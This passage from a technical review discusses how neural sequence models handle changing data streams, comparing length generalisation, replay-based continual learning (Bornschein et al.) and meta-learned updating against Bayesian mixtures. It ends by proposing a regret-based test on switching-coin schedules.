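The prior over changes may also depend on the length of the sequence. With the partition tree source, the single most likely switching point is after toss 128 in a sequence of 256 tosses and after toss 2,048 in one of 4,096. Genewein and colleagues found evidence that this dependence affects trained networks. Networks trained on 32 tosses also did worse on shorter sequences, even though every position in them had appeared in training.

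The available results show gradual decline more often than collapse. The networks that Genewein and colleagues trained on 256 tosses got worse on sequences of up to 4,096, but their predictions remained reasonably good, and LSTMs held up best. The transformer in the wind-tunnel tests also got worse gradually, with no sudden change at the training length. Neither test used sequences nearly as long as an agent's lifetime.

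A network can avoid unfamiliar positions by seeing only a sliding window of recent symbols. The positions inside the window stay the same however long the history grows. But the network loses any information that leaves the window unless it has stored that information elsewhere, such as in its parameters.

### Updating the parameters during use

*Transformers for Supervised Online Continual Learning* (Bornschein, Li and Rannen-Triki, 2024) combines a sliding window with continued training. Its transformer reads a stream of images and predicts each image's label before seeing the answer. The transformer adapts to sudden changes by attending to recent images and their labels, while gradient descent keeps adjusting its parameters.

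The system also replays old data. It runs several copies of the stream alongside the new data, and each copy goes through earlier examples in their original order. At step t, each copy jumps back to the beginning with probability 1/t, which spreads the replay about evenly over the past. All the copies train the same parameters.

The researchers first tested the system on handwritten characters, in a stream of 100 tasks. Each task picked ten of the 47 character classes at random and assigned them new labels, so the same letter could be a 3 in one task and a 7 in the next. The transformer did poorly for the first 10 to 20 tasks. After about 30, it needed only a few examples to learn a new labelling, and it kept improving until at least the hundredth task. Without replay, it usually failed to develop this ability. Replay forces the same parameters to work for many contradictory labellings, which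 they can do only if the network infers the current labelling from its context.

The main test used about 37 million photographs in chronological order, and the task was to predict where each one was taken. The best earlier methods had an average accuracy of about 38%. The new system reached 67% when it learned to process images from scratch and 70% with an image-processing network already trained on other data. It needed to learn both by attending to recent examples and by updating its parameters. Without attention to recent examples, accuracy was 19%. Performance was also worse when the researchers stopped updating the parameters partway through, even if the network had already seen more than 10 million photographs.

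The gain is large, but it is unclear how much of it comes from anticipating change. Photographs from the same place often appear close together in the stream, and a version that saw only the earlier labels, and no images, was right 18% of the time. Recognising that a new photograph resembles a recent one also helps, but it relies on past examples rather than anticipating change. In the test with characters, the new labels were random, so no learner could have predicted them. The best possible predictor was not known for either test, so it is unclear how far the system was from the ideal.

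### How this differs from Bayesian updating

Gradient descent on a data stream tends to overwrite what a network learned earlier, because each step changes shared parameters to fit only the newest data. *Recasting Continual Learning as Sequence Modeling* (Lee, Son and Kim, 2023) attributes this problem, known as catastrophic forgetting, to the learner's limited access to past data.

Discounting old data can be reasonable. A Bayesian who is confident that the coin has switched also gives the earlier tosses little weight in the next forecast. But the evidence determines how much weight they get, and they still count towards the posterior of every hypothesis about the schedule. In the running average in the table, a toss loses a tenth of its influence at every step regardless of the evidence, so only 12% is left after 20 more tosses. The average therefore makes the same error after the thousandth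 switch as after the tenth.

A larger network trained by gradient descent could in principle do better, since its parameters can store a rule about switches as well as a current estimate. But learning that rule takes more data when the network sees each example only once. Bai, Shuai and colleagues found that their time-aware network needed roughly 2,500 examples under this restriction, compared with about 250 when it could revisit them. Exact Bayesian updating uses all the information in an observation the first time, so seeing the same observation again would change nothing.

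Replay reduces forgetting but biases predictions towards the past. In Bornschein and colleagues' system, the parameters move towards values that would have predicted well at every point in the past, weighted about equally. The network can adjust its predictions to the present only if its context contains enough information to tell those points apart. A network with a window of 512 examples can learn a schedule that repeats every 40, but if the schedule repeats every 5,000, the window may not contain enough to identify the current stage, and the network would need some other record of the time.

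Networks that keep training can also lose plasticity, the ability to learn new things. Bornschein and colleagues associate their transformer's early difficulties with this problem. A Bayesian mixture does not lose this ability, because any hypothesis that still has positive weight can regain weight once the evidence supports it.

Lee and colleagues suggest meta-training a sequence model on many episodes of continual learning, so that during use it updates its internal state by reading an episode, without gradient descent. The network can then learn an update rule that is more flexible than gradient descent. In a standard transformer, the computation needed to read an episode grows with the square of its length, while some variants keep a state of fixed size. This approach is closer to Bayesian updating, but new episodes must resemble those used in meta-training, so length and unfamiliar change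 are again problems.

Some evidence favours relying on the context, where it suffices, over updating parameters. *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks* cites a finding that language models often generalise more broadly from information in their context than from the same kind of information learned by fine-tuning. The review attributes this to the context updating a posterior, while fine-tuning changes the prior itself and may fit it to a narrow set of tasks. Bornschein and colleagues warn that if many people share a model whose parameters are updated during use, any user could cause harmful errors for the others. They oppose deploying such systems without extensive safety checks.

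Meulemans and colleagues cite work by De Silva and colleagues and by Bornschein and colleagues when they call the problem open, so neither line of work had solved it by November 2025.

### What a convincing test would need

Bornschein and colleagues argue that a separate test set makes little sense for changing data because it ignores the order of the examples. In an epidemic, for instance, filling in a missing week from the weeks around it may be much easier than predicting the next one. They recommend adding up the learner's loss as it works through the whole stream. If the best predictor is known, subtracting its loss from this total gives the regret over one long history, which Solomonoff's theorem bounds.

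The pattern of change should also be new to the network. One could train it on many kinds of schedule but hold out some that have short programs, such as one that rotates through stretches of 10, 20 and 30 tosses. The training distribution has to be broad enough to give the new schedule some weight. If it included only schedules with equal stretches, the meta-training theorem predicts that even a perfect network would fail on the rotation.

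A simple Bayesian baseline for this test takes the coin's two biases as given and considers every repeating pattern of three stretches, each between 1 and 50 tosses long. There are 125,000 such patterns, few enough for a computer to update all their probabilities after each toss. With equal priors, the mixture's regret never exceeds 17 bits. The predictor that expects a switch with probability 1/20 at every toss could lose up to about 29,000 bits more than the true source over 100,000 tosses. A network's regret would level off if it had discovered the pattern, but keep rising if it only reacted quickly to switches. Asking for a forecast 100 tosses ahead, without revealing the tosses in between, would separate the two kinds of network even more clearly.

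Each of the existing experiments covers part of this. Genewein and colleagues measured regret against exact baselines, but on at most 4,096 tosses and without new regular schedules. De Silva and colleagues used streams of up to 50,000 steps, but built the right period into the encoding of time. Bornschein and colleagues used a single history of 37 million examples, but had no baseline. A combined test would still omit the case that most concerns Meulemans and colleagues, in which the world changes because other agents in it are learning to predict the network. The ideal forecast then depends on an oracle that no computer can run, so researchers would have to measure success in some other way.
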